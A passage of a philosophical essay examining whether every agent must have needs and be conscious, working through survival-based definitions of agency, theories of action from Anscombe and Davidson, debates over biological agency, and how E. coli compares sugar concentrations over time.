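# Agency, need and consciousness: whether acting requires need, memory, a self/other distinction and experience

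## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely being moved or changed. A person exercises it when reaching for a book, but not when their arm jerks in a muscle spasm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry points out that a fire is active when it burns a log, but does not act in the way that ants do when they build a nest. Philosophers and biologists disagree about what makes the difference. Some define agents as things that keep acting so as to keep themselves in existence. A stronger, disputed claim, which builds on this definition, is that only things with needs can act and only conscious things can have needs, so every agent is conscious.

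The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good test case. It swims by rotating its flagella, the thin filaments on its surface. It travels in a roughly straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. When the concentration of sugar rises along its path, it tumbles less often and so drifts towards the sugar, which biologists call chemotaxis. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) counts the bacterium as an agent because it is a distinct individual, is the source of its own movements and regulates them in a way that helps to keep it alive. It also needs the sugar in one ordinary sense, since it will die without sugar or some other food. Whether it feels anything, such as hunger, is much harder to say, and nobody can tell by watching it swim. If the stronger claim were right, though, the fact that the bacterium acts would be enough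 to prove that it feels.

### The definition and the argument

The survival-based definition, in the form discussed here, has four parts. An agent acts recurrently, and memory supports the pattern of its action. It is distinct from its surroundings, so what it does differs from what happens to it. Its action also serves its own survival. The bacterium seems to meet all four conditions. It runs and tumbles throughout its life, a membrane separates it from the water, and the sugar fuels the chemistry that keeps it whole. Memory is the least obvious part, but a cell that responds to a *rise* in concentration must carry some trace of what the concentration was a moment earlier. Whether such a trace counts as memory is debatable. None of the four parts mentions feeling, so meeting the definition does not settle whether a thing is conscious.

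Published definitions partly overlap with this one. Barandiaran and colleagues describe an agent as a system that "systematically and repeatedly" modulates its exchanges with its environment, according to norms set by its own conditions of survival. Their formal definition doesn't include memory, and they allow for agents that are not alive. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, a survey of agency in biology, treats as typical a definition by Sultan and colleagues, who describe agency as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. That definition doesn't include memory either. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), describes agency as an entity's capacity to act in the world for its own reasons, and doesn't mention survival.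 In robotics, the word can cover any system that responds to its environment, which would include a thermostat.

Ball suggests that biology may do better with several overlapping definitions of agency than with a rigid boundary drawn too early. That is sensible advice for a research programme, but it is less helpful for assessing a claim about *every* agent, because the truth of such a claim depends on which things are agents.

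Set out in steps, the argument has two premises:

- **Need premise:** every agent has needs.
- **Consciousness premise:** whatever has needs is conscious.
- **Conclusion:** every agent is conscious.

The argument is valid. If all agents have needs and everything with needs is conscious, then all agents are conscious. A single agent without consciousness would therefore show that at least one premise is false. But a false premise would not show that the conclusion is false. Someone who believes on other grounds that every living cell has feelings will think the conclusion true of bacteria even if the argument from need fails.

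The argument as a whole has no identifiable author, but different people defend parts of it. Barandiaran and colleagues, for instance, connect agency with self-maintenance but do not claim that agents are conscious. They recommend the concept of agency partly because it lets researchers study behaving systems without first settling disputes over words such as "mind" and "conscious being". It would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to them, or to anyone else who defends one part of it.

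### Three senses of "need"

A valid form guarantees nothing if a word changes its meaning halfway through, and "need" has at least three meanings that matter here.

A *conditional need* is whatever something requires for some end, no matter who sets the end. A car needs fuel to run, even though its driver, not the car, has a stake in its running.

An *organismic need* is what a living thing requires to stay alive or function well, whether or not it feels the lack. In *Absolute Biological Needs*, McLeod argues that such needs are objective, exist throughout the plant and animal kingdoms, and do not depend on any person's goals or purposes. McLeod thus rejects the view that they are only conditional needs, on which a plant needs water only in the sense that it must have water *if* it is to live. On McLeod's account, the plant needs water even if its gardener wants it dead.

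A *felt need* is a need that its owner experiences as a feeling, such as hunger or breathlessness. In humans, organismic and felt needs often occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a person short of vitamin D needs more of it but may feel nothing, while a smoker may feel an urgent need for a cigarette that the body would be better off without.

Keeping one meaning fixed through both premises gives three different arguments:

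| "Need" means | "Every agent has needs" | "Whatever has needs is conscious" |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional need | Close to trivial, since any action requires something, if only energy | False, unless cars are conscious |
| Organismic need | True if agents must be living things that maintain themselves | False, unless plants are conscious |
| Felt need | Disputed, since it already implies that every agent feels | True by definition |

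In every row, one premise is easy to accept and the argument depends on the other. If "need" means a felt need, the Need premise is as contentious as the conclusion it is supposed to support, because anyone who doubts that bacteria are conscious will doubt that they feel needs for the same reasons.

The argument is most persuasive when the meaning of "need" shifts unnoticed. The bacterium needs sugar (organismic need); to need something is to feel the lack of it (felt need); therefore the bacterium feels. Each step sounds right by itself, but the premises are that all agents have organismic needs and that everything with felt needs is conscious, and these do not settle whether agents are conscious. A defender has to add the premise that every agent with organismic needs also feels some of them. This premise need not cover plants, if plants do not act. It could rest on the claim that a bodily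 lack leads to action, rather than just wilting, only when the organism feels it. That is a substantial claim about how needs produce behaviour, and it does not follow from the meaning of "need".

### What "conscious" means

"Conscious" is also ambiguous. The argument uses it to mean *phenomenally conscious*. An entity is conscious in this sense if, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that entity. *The Motivational Regress*, a post on the web forum LessWrong that makes a related argument linking motivation to consciousness, uses the same definition, drawn from Nagel and David Chalmers. The definition requires no minimum level of intelligence, so a creature that felt only one dull ache would be conscious.

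Having access to information is different from having experience. Philosophers use Ned Block's term *access consciousness* when information is available to a system for reasoning, for report and for controlling what it does. A navigation program can use a car's position to plan a route and announce the next turn, but nobody concludes from this alone that the program experiences the road. The same caution applies to the bacterium. Barandiaran and colleagues write that "from the point of view of the bacterium" the environment is just a succession of changes in the intensity of one variable, with no layout in space. This describes the information that can affect how the cell swims. Reading it as a report of what the cell experiences would assume that the cell has experiences, which is the point in dispute.

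*Self-consciousness* requires more than phenomenal consciousness, since it involves awareness of oneself as oneself. An infant may be in pain without thinking that it is the one in pain. A conclusion that every agent is self-conscious would be far less plausible, and the argument does not support it. *Wakefulness* is also distinct from phenomenal consciousness. Dreamers have experiences while asleep, and some patients with severe brain damage open their eyes and cycle between sleep and waking without showing any sign of awareness. A biologist's report that an animal is awake and responsive therefore leaves open whether it is phenomenally conscious.

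Agency also differs from moral agency and from the sense of agency. A *moral agent* can be responsible for what it does, and so can deserve praise or blame. A cat that stalks a bird acts but does no wrong. Whether moral agency requires consciousness is a separate question. The *sense of agency* is the experience of doing something, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes as a sense of control and of being the owner of the action. Because it is an experience, it requires consciousness, but it is not the same thing as acting. The psychologist Daniel Wegner collected cases in which one occurs without the other, including illusions of control, where people feel that they are bringing about something they are not. His theory of how the feeling arises has lost most of its support, but the distinction does not depend on it. An argument that something is conscious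 because it acts therefore cannot just assume that whatever acts has a sense of acting.

### Action according to Anscombe and Davidson

Many twentieth-century philosophers of action would have denied that the bacterium acts. On the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963, intentional action is the basic notion, and an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose that someone comes home, flips a switch, lights the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Anscombe and Davidson treat the flipping and the alerting as one event. That event is intentional under the description "flipping the switch", so alerting the burglar is something the person did, though not intentionally. If a dizzy spell had thrown the person against the switch, the event would not have been intentional under any description,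 so it would not have been an action.

On this conception, to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Davidson added that the reason consists of a desire and a belief, and that this pair also *causes* the action. He argued from cases in which people have more reasons than they act on. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one at Gus's barbershop. He also wants a cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either pair would justify the trip, but if Larry went for the haircut, Davidson held that the first pair was his reason because it caused him to go. A. I. Melden had argued in 1961 that such explanations cannot be causal, because causes and effects must be logically independent, and a desire to signal a turn is logically connected to the act of signalling. Davidson pointed out that this confuses events with descriptions of them. Calling a burn a "sunburn" implies that the sun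 caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still separate events.

Anscombe's position in this dispute is less clear than textbooks tend to suggest. Elisabeth Pacherie's 2025 article on action in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Anscombe among those who denied that reasons are causes, but the Stanford entry on action says that she did not clearly embrace all the theses Davidson attacked. Either way, the causal part of the standard account is Davidson's.

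Davidson himself saw that causation by the right belief and desire is not enough for action. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement that would get him what he wanted, but the loosening happened to him and was not something he did. Harry Frankfurt's response is to consider what happens during a movement as well as what precedes it. In action, the agent guides the movement as it unfolds. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls the movements of its legs, which makes its walking a low-level kind of active doing. The example does not require the spider to have reasons.

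Davidson held that a creature must have the concept of belief to have beliefs, that this takes higher-order thought, and that only creatures with language are capable of it. On this view, animals have no beliefs and cannot act intentionally. He also defined actions as events that are intentional under some description. As the Stanford entry on action observes, he therefore seems committed to the view that animals never act at all, though he apparently never addressed the question in that form. Most people would take this as a reason to re-examine the premises. Pacherie's article lists a cat pouncing on a mouse, a bird building a nest, a zebra grazing and an infant reaching for a toy. All are plainly purposive, and none need involve practical reasoning or an intention that one could state in a sentence. The same is true of much habitual or impulsive behaviour in adult humans.

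Crediting animals with simpler beliefs and desires may save the standard account for cats, but it looks strained for simpler organisms, whose behaviour can often be explained as well by drives, which need not represent any goal. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) argues that philosophers struggle to give a positive account of more elementary agency because they have taken human intentional action as their model case. They can say that a bacterium lacks intentions, reasons and deliberation, but not what distinguishes its swimming from the drifting of a grain of pollen. Her book therefore examines simpler behaviour and the minimal conditions it must meet to count as agency.

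The standard account can survive these objections if its defenders narrow its scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency suggests reading it as a theory of one central kind of agency, the intentional kind, which leaves room for more basic kinds that involve no mental representation. Which kinds count as agency matters a great deal to the claim that every agent is conscious. If only creatures with language and reasons can act, then the agents we know of are human beings, whose consciousness is not in doubt. The claim is then true of them, but for reasons that have nothing to do with need. It becomes interesting, and could more easily be false, only once agency extends to creatures whose consciousness is uncertain. That requires an account of action that does not begin from beliefs and desires. Barandiaran and colleagues offer one on which even a bacterium has a goal of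 its own, which is to go on existing.

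## Why define agency by survival?

The idea that a bacterium has a goal of its own owes most to Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about metabolism in the 1960s. A stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, but an organism has to keep replacing its matter. It takes matter in, turns some of it into parts of itself and gets rid of the rest, and if this exchange stops, sooner or later it dies. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". The organism is free because its organisation lasts while its molecules come and go, and needy because it must always find more matter. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, points out that for Jonas the freedom and the need grow together. An animal that moves can live on distant food but has to travel to reach it, and more capable agents tend to depend on more things. Jonas also credited all living things with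 some form of inwardness, but the argument about metabolism does not require that.

An organism has to do something to keep existing, and this is what matters for a theory of agency. A stone does nothing to remain a stone, so it makes no sense to ask how well it is doing. In a 1968 essay quoted by Barandiaran and colleagues, Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact account of what organisms do than Jonas's philosophical one, introducing the term *autopoiesis* in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts and boundary. A cell's reactions, for example, make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than itself. Maturana and Varela at first held that purposes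 belong only to an observer's description of such systems, but Varela later changed his mind. *Life after Kant* (2002), which he wrote with Andreas Weber, combines autopoiesis with ideas from Jonas and Kant. Kant had said that the parts of an organism exist by means of one another and for one another's sake. He thought that we have to judge organisms in this way but cannot know that they really have purposes. Weber and Varela argued that they do, because a system that would disintegrate if it stopped producing itself has a stake in what happens around it. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to such a system.

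In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that self-production, or autopoiesis, is all-or-nothing. A cell with plenty of sugar produces itself, and so does a cell that will starve within the hour. Autopoiesis distinguishes both from a dead cell but not from each other, so it cannot explain how things could be going worse for the starving one. Being tough enough to survive a shortage would not explain it either. Di Paolo proposed that a system must also have *adaptivity*, the capacity to distinguish changes that take it towards the limits of its survival from changes that take it away from them, and to counteract the dangerous ones in time. An action then begins when the system registers a bad trend and responds, and ends when the trend has reversed and the system stops responding.

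### Three conditions for agency

In 2009, Di Paolo, Xabier Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde published a definition of agency that drew heavily on Di Paolo's argument. They complained that earlier definitions relied on undefined words such as "sensing", "acting" and "goal". For instance, one well-known artificial intelligence textbook counted as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, which doesn't explain what acting is. Barandiaran and colleagues started instead from a loose description that they hoped nobody would dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in an environment. They then turned each part into a condition for agency.

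The *individuality* condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone uses them together. Gravity holds a planetary system together, but astronomers decide by convention what belongs to it. A cell produces its own boundary, so it doesn't need an observer to draw one. If it did, we would also have to explain who drew the observer's boundary.

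*Interactional asymmetry* is the condition that the agent, and not the environment, is the source of what it does. This is hard to state precisely. One proposal, which draws on work by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, is that an agent supplies and channels the energy for its actions. That fits a bacterium, which burns fuel to swim but not to drift in a current. It does not fit a gliding bird. The wind provides most of the energy, yet the bird is flying towards a target, steering with slight movements of its wings. One might reply that these movements cause the flight, but then energy no longer determines what counts as the cause.

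Another proposal is to use statistics to identify the source of an interaction. A system counts as the source if changes inside it regularly precede and predict changes in its relation to the world. This test has trouble distinguishing someone who dives off a cliff into the sea, which is an action, from someone who trips over the edge, which is not. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, so the measurements would hardly differ after the first split second, and it would take a large sample of nearly identical falls to detect the difference statistically.

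Barandiaran and colleagues therefore gave up on finding the stronger cause and looked at who sets the terms of the interaction. They write the idea as follows:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* that of the environment. The functions *F* and *G* give the rate at which each changes. Both rates depend on both states, so in these two equations neither the agent nor the environment is in control. *Q* stands for the conditions under which the two interact, and *p* for the conditions the agent can alter. The last equation introduces an asymmetry, because a change in *p* over some period *T* depends on the agent's state alone. The diver's muscles change one condition, the ground underfoot, and gravity then causes the fall. A bird that tilts its wings changes how the wind acts on it. Neither the diver nor the bird has to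 be in control all the time. The equations include the wider conditions *Q* because the same leg movements would produce only a hop if the diver were standing in a field.

The three admit a weakness in this formulation. The person who builds the model can often choose whether to treat something as a condition of an interaction or as one more variable within it, so the distinction still partly depends on an observer, which they aimed to avoid.

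The remaining condition is *normativity*. When Parkinson's disease makes a person's hand shake, the person is clearly an individual and the shaking comes from their own nerves and muscles, but it is not something they do. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, this is because the tremor lacks a norm. It is not a response to anything the person's body or mind requires, so it can neither succeed nor fail. Shivering looks much like a tremor and is no more deliberate, but a body shivers when it is cold and stops when it is warm enough, so a shiver that produced no heat would have failed.

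Their paper applies the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
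| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium that swims in a way that depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten's body sets a norm, since it has to stay warm, but its mother does the warming. The tremor is the reverse, because the person's body produces the movement but no norm governs it. However, the tremor is a less clear example than the table suggests. The same paper also holds that an agent must act as a whole, not because some isolated part of it has been triggered, and a tremor comes from an isolated part. One could therefore say that the person is not the source of the tremor in the relevant sense, in which case the example would not show that a norm is needed as well. Shivering may have the same problem, and the paper leaves open how to treat reflexes.

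### The definition in full

The three conditions describe what an agent is like. Barandiaran and colleagues also wanted to specify what kind of organisation would produce something that meets them. In their final definition, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C (a way of interacting) with an environment E if and only if:

1. S is an *open autonomous system*. It is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down in isolation. Its environment consists of the outside processes that affect it and that it affects. It depends on certain conditions, which its own organisation determines and which depend in turn on the environment.
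2. S *modulates C adaptively*. It changes the constraints on how it and its environment interact, and the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

Individuality comes from the network, asymmetry from the modulation, and norms from what the network has to do to last. The definition applies to one coupling at a time, so a person can be an agent when walking across a room but not when trembling. It requires only that an action help to maintain *some* of the system's processes, so a bacterium's turn can count even if its survival does not depend on it. All living things that have to regulate their interactions qualify, and self-sustaining patterns of habit or brain activity might too. Most robots do not qualify, because engineers choose what counts as part of the robot and what counts as success.

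Definitions of agency based on self-maintenance differ in which processes they count. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, count all the basic processes of life as agency, including metabolism, cell division and the growth of plants. The philosopher Álvaro Moreno, whose work they discuss, reserves the word for processes that manage an organism's relations with its environment. One argument for the broader view is that even keeping a cell membrane at the right fluidity takes constant activity. But the broader view also makes every beat of a sleeping person's heart an action, so it becomes hard to distinguish what an organism does from what merely happens in it. The 2009 definition keeps that distinction because it requires the system to change how it interacts with its surroundings.

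### From precariousness to a norm

The most ambitious part of the account is its explanation of where norms come from. It has to show how a collection of chemicals could fail at anything, given that planets cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

Barandiaran compares the ways in which things last. Rocks and crystals last because forces hold their parts together, and they need no supply of energy. Whirlpools and hurricanes last only while energy and matter flow through them. Heating a thin layer of liquid from below can make it organise itself into a pattern of circulating cells, called Bénard cells, and the pattern helps to keep itself going. But it can do nothing to save itself when the heating stops, and neither can a tornado when the weather changes. In both, the molecules all contribute in much the same way, so there are no specialised parts. Networks of chemical reactions can have such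 parts, because molecules of different shapes do different jobs.

His simplest example of an agent is a *protocell*, a hypothetical forerunner of living cells, in which three reactions form a loop:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

*F* is food that enters from outside and *W* is waste. One molecule of A yields a B, the B yields a C, and the C combines with food to make two molecules of A, so the loop makes more A than it uses. It also makes *M*, the molecules of the membrane that encloses it. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than it is replaced. If the membrane lets food in too fast, the cell bursts, and if it lets food in too slowly, the reactions run down.

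The argument for norms starts from the way the protocell's processes depend on each other. Each would stop without support from the others, so the whole is *precarious*, meaning that it lasts only because of what its parts do. It survives only within certain limits, such as a minimum rate of membrane production, and the chemistry fixes those limits whether or not anyone observes them. From these descriptive facts, Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that there is something an organism ought to do, whatever it is in fact doing, and that this is so for the organism itself and not just for someone studying it. On this view, a protocell that takes in too little food has failed by a standard that comes from its own organisation.

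The argument depends mostly on the last step, and much of the dispute about the account is over whether that step is legitimate. If the earlier steps are right, they identify conditions that affect whether the system continues and that no designer or observer chose.

### A simulated cell that steers by its metabolism

The protocell regulates itself through its membrane, but people more readily recognise agency in something that moves. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010), Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo simulated a protocell that runs and tumbles like *E. coli*. In standard models of bacterial chemotaxis, receptors detect a chemical outside the cell, and a fixed pathway adjusts how often the cell tumbles. Egbert and his colleagues instead made tumbling depend on a product of the cell's own metabolism. The cell tended to keep going when its metabolism was working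 well and to change direction when it was working badly.

The simulated cell moved towards substances that it could use and away from a substance that disrupted its reactions, though it had no separate detector for either. A cell with a fixed response to one chemical will keep swimming towards that chemical even if it can no longer digest it, and will ignore a new food that its receptors do not fit. The simulated cell responds to a substance's effect on its metabolism, so its behaviour changes when its chemistry changes. The model shows that very simple machinery can produce this behaviour, but not that the cell had norms of its own, since the programmers wrote both the reactions and the link between metabolism and tumbling.

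Real *E. coli* doesn't fit the account neatly. In the late 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that it swims towards some chemicals that it can barely metabolise and fails to respond to others that it metabolises well. Later researchers found bacteria whose chemotaxis does depend on metabolism, and the 2009 table explicitly describes one of these. But much of the swimming that makes *E. coli* the favourite example of a minimal agent relies on a fairly fixed sensory pathway, which usually leads the cell to food because natural selection favoured cells in which it did. This raises the question of whether "agency" explains anything that natural selection doesn't.

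### Does biology need the concept?

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue mainly against the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determined activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that if an organism's goals are the outcomes that raised its ancestors' fitness, such as finding a mate or fighting off an infection, then being directed at goals is just being adapted, and biologists already have a theory of adaptation. If goals are mental representations, then only animals with complex nervous systems have them. If goals are neither, it is unclear what evidence could show what an organism's goal is. For example, if a stem cell dies before it becomes a specialised cell, it is unclear how we could tell whether its goal was to specialise or to die.

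DiFrisco and Gawne reject the common view that a goal is a state a system reliably reaches from many starting points and despite disturbances. They argue that animals reliably die and reliably stay close to the ground, and nobody regards these as goals. They also deny that misguided behaviour reveals some purpose beyond adaptation. Some insects lay their eggs on glass panes or car bonnets, apparently because they mistake these surfaces for water. The behaviour is useless now, but it exists because the same cues once led to water.

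These arguments affect the survival-based definition less than they affect some others. Barandiaran and colleagues try to say which mechanisms produce agency, so they do not claim that it escapes mechanistic explanation. Nor are they simply renaming adaptation, because an organism can have different goals under their definition than under one based on natural selection. A protocell that formed by chance would have no ancestors, and so no history of selection, but on their account it would still have norms. Conversely, males of the small marsupial genus *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, which makes sense as a way to leave offspring but not as a way to stay alive. Showing that the two concepts differ does not show that biologists need both, and DiFrisco and Gawne can still ask what experiment would turn out differently if the protocell had norms.

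The philosopher Samir Okasha is also sceptical. In Quanta Magazine, he separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the claim that they behave *as if* they were. He suspects that "agency" is often a grand name for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always known about. *Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) describes Okasha's own survey of the concept, which runs from a minimal sense, in which the source of movement is internal, to a maximal one, in which an action expresses a prior mental intention. Versions that involve norms, including the 2009 definition, lie in between. The 2009 definition has an advantage here because it offers a test for telling real agents from as-if agents, which is whether the system's own continuation depends on how well it regulates itself.

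The test sometimes gives results that defenders of biological agency may not like. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball discusses a 1940s film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which simple geometric shapes seem to chase one another. He argues that viewers are right to detect goals in the film and go wrong only if they attribute those goals to the shapes rather than to the filmmakers. He then says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues its prey just as truly as a fox pursues a hare. But a phage cannot propel itself. It drifts until it bumps into a host, and it has no metabolism of its own to maintain. By the 2009 conditions, it is at best an as-if agent.

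Ball's main argument, which does not depend on the phage, is that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival to explanation by natural selection, when agency is one of the things that selection has produced. Biologists still need optics to explain vision, even though vision evolved by selection. Likewise, we cannot predict whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, or which way the hare will turn, just from knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares. That depends on how hungry the fox is, what the ground is like and what each animal has learned. Ball wants a theory of how organisms combine such information and settle conflicts between goals. He agrees with DiFrisco and Gawne that some enthusiasts have claimed too much, and that it is fair to ask how to identify a goal that an animal never reaches.

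Sonia Sultan, one of the biologists DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, says they have misunderstood her. In a 2022 paper, she, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh proposed that attention to agency could fill gaps in gene-centred explanations of how organisms develop, what they inherit and where new traits come from. She told Quanta Magazine that there is nothing "spooky" about agency, by which she means a physical outcome of natural processes that involves no conscious desire. She regards its presence across the living world as a testable hypothesis. If that is what she means, her view is quite different from the one DiFrisco and Gawne attack. Their complaint about circularity would still apply to anyone who explained a particular response by saying that the organism has agency, since that only repeats that it can respond.

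Kevin Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter concede more, saying that agency needs a proper naturalistic theory before it can guide research. Potter suggests working towards one by developing measurable indicators for different aspects of agency. Mitchell resists any checklist that would sort everything into agents and non-agents, because he doubts that agency is that kind of phenomenon. He thinks that researchers who study behaviour in whole organisms and in its ecological setting will be investigating agency anyway. Quanta Magazine's essay, which is sympathetic to the concept, acknowledges that no proper naturalistic theory of agency exists yet. DiFrisco and Gawne therefore seem to be right, for now, that the concept lacks a productive research programme, but this leaves open whether bacteria are agents.

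Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, who want goals to be real, raise a related worry in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory* about theories that identify a system's ends with constraints on its internal processes. If the constraints are enough to produce the behaviour, they ask, what is left for the ends to do? They propose that behaviour directed at an end must, at least in principle, differ measurably from behaviour that is not. They suggest, in what they call a speculative proposal, that ends show up as extra unpredictability in the body. This is a large assumption, and perhaps an unnecessary one. As Ball points out, ice really melts even though the melting consists entirely of what its molecules do, and no one looks for an additional effect of melting. If having a goal consists in having a certain organisation, the goal does whatever the organisation does. The harder problem is whether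 any organisation could amount to a *norm*.

### Can "it would cease to exist otherwise" ground "it ought to"?

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda argues that the survival-based account, which he calls the organisational account, gets the wrong result here. One of his objections resembles Di Paolo's objection to autopoiesis. If an organism's norms are the conditions for its existence, an organism that fails to meet one should cease to exist. But an animal can miss an insect and go hungry for a while, or have a body temperature that stays slightly too high, and still survive.

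This objection is not very persuasive against the 2009 definition. That definition borrows the idea of adaptivity precisely so that things can go better or worse for an organism while it is still alive, and it allows an action to correct an imbalance that poses no direct threat. The missed insect leaves the animal with a little less in reserve. This reply may not cover every case, since some failures seem to make no difference to survival at all, but it covers the ones Fulda mentions.

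Fulda's other objection is more fundamental. The claim that swimming up a glucose gradient keeps a bacterium alive describes an effect of the swimming, whereas the claim that the bacterium swims *in order to* get glucose implies that, if its usual route had failed, it would have tried another that led to the same end. In that sense the goal requires the means, and one can judge the means as appropriate or not. Fulda argues that no fact about what happens to keep a system going amounts to such a requirement. He prefers an account by Walsh, on which a goal is a state that an organism tends to reach flexibly by responding to the opportunities around it. But that account does not specify which physical systems have goals, as Fulda acknowledges, and it has to deal with DiFrisco and Gawne's examples of death and gravity. He therefore recommends using the organism's behaviour to identify its goals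 and the organisational account to explain what makes such behaviour physically possible.

A candle flame's heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and if it stopped doing so, the flame would go out. Yet it would be odd to say that the flame *ought* to vaporise wax, or that a flame in a draught is failing. Both the flame and the bacterium would cease to exist if they stopped doing what sustains them, so this cannot be enough for a norm. Judging from what he says about tornadoes, Barandiaran would answer that a flame has no specialised parts and cannot change the conditions on which it depends. This is a real difference, but it means that a norm requires regulation as well as precariousness. Regulation alone is not enough either, if a thermostat's only standard is the temperature that someone has set.

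Perhaps the two together are enough for a modest kind of norm. The process that steers the bacterium can work well or badly, and whether it keeps working depends partly on how well it has worked so far. We can therefore say that a bacterium swimming away from its only food has gone wrong, without bringing in a standard from outside. But this standard only covers how well the bacterium maintains itself. It doesn't follow that survival is *good for* the bacterium, or that anyone, such as a doctor prescribing an antibiotic, has a reason to promote it. Jonas treated continued existence as the organism's own goal from the start, and McLeod treats biological needs as objective. Precariousness alone does not prove either of these substantive claims about value or purpose.

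If the Need premise is about the needs of organisms, the 2009 definition makes it true of living agents, since each depends on conditions, such as food or warmth, that it has to help secure. But someone who thinks a thing could act without maintaining itself will reject the definition.

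## Does agency need repetition and memory?

The survival-based definition also requires that an agent act repeatedly and that memory support the pattern of its action. Both conditions are easy to accept without much thought, because every familiar agent acts many times and retains some effect of its actions.

"Recurrent" can mean at least three things. An agent may repeat the same kind of act, as *E. coli* does each time it tumbles. A need may return after the agent has met it, as hunger does a few hours after a meal. Or the result of each act may affect the next, as when a climber reaches one hold and chooses the next from there. These can occur separately. A Parkinsonian tremor repeats a movement several times a second without meeting any need. A cat that lives on mice one week and scraps the next meets a returning need in different ways. A climber may finish a route without making the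 same move twice, though each move depends on the one before.

The definition requires that needs recur, because action must serve survival, and Barandiaran and colleagues describe an organism's need for outside matter and energy as permanent. It requires repetition only loosely, since an agent has to keep acting but its acts can differ. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow long gaps between acts, and agents that can only halt an interaction.

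Feedback is not part of the definition, but it is hard to see how action could reliably serve survival without it. A cell that kept swimming regardless of where its last run had taken it would reach food only by luck. But feedback doesn't require memory. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the room warms up, and the warmer air makes the thermostat turn the heating off. The first switch affects the second through the room's temperature, so the thermostat doesn't have to store anything. Requiring memory is therefore a further condition, and *E. coli* shows what memory can add.

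### How *E. coli* compares the present with the recent past

Each of the bacterium's flagella has a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that drives a run. When they turn clockwise, the flagella work independently and the cell tumbles. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) gives the average length of a tumble as only about a tenth of a second and describes the length of a run as random. In uniform surroundings, the chance of a tumble in the next instant is the same however long the cell has been running.

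The cell has to compare sugar concentrations at different times. Berg explains why comparing the concentrations at its two ends would not work for something so small that swims so fast. A moving cell always absorbs more molecules at the front than at the back, so this comparison would indicate more sugar ahead whichever way the cell swam.

In *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Macnab and Koshland (1972) showed that bacteria respond to changes in concentration over time. They suddenly switched cells of *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, from one uniform concentration of an attractive chemical to another. Neither solution contained a gradient, so any response had to depend on the change over time. A sudden drop made the cells tumble, and a sudden rise made them swim unusually smoothly. The paper lists "memory" among its keywords.

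Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back in time the comparison reaches. They tethered *E. coli* cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the cell body instead, and released tiny pulses of attractant from a pipette. After a pulse, the motor was more likely than usual to turn anticlockwise for about a second, then less likely for about three seconds. One can calculate from this response how the cell will react to any small change in concentration. The cell gives the last second a positive weight and the preceding three seconds a negative weight, and responds to the difference. Because the two effects were equal in total size, the weights cancel, and a constant concentration has no effect, however high it is.

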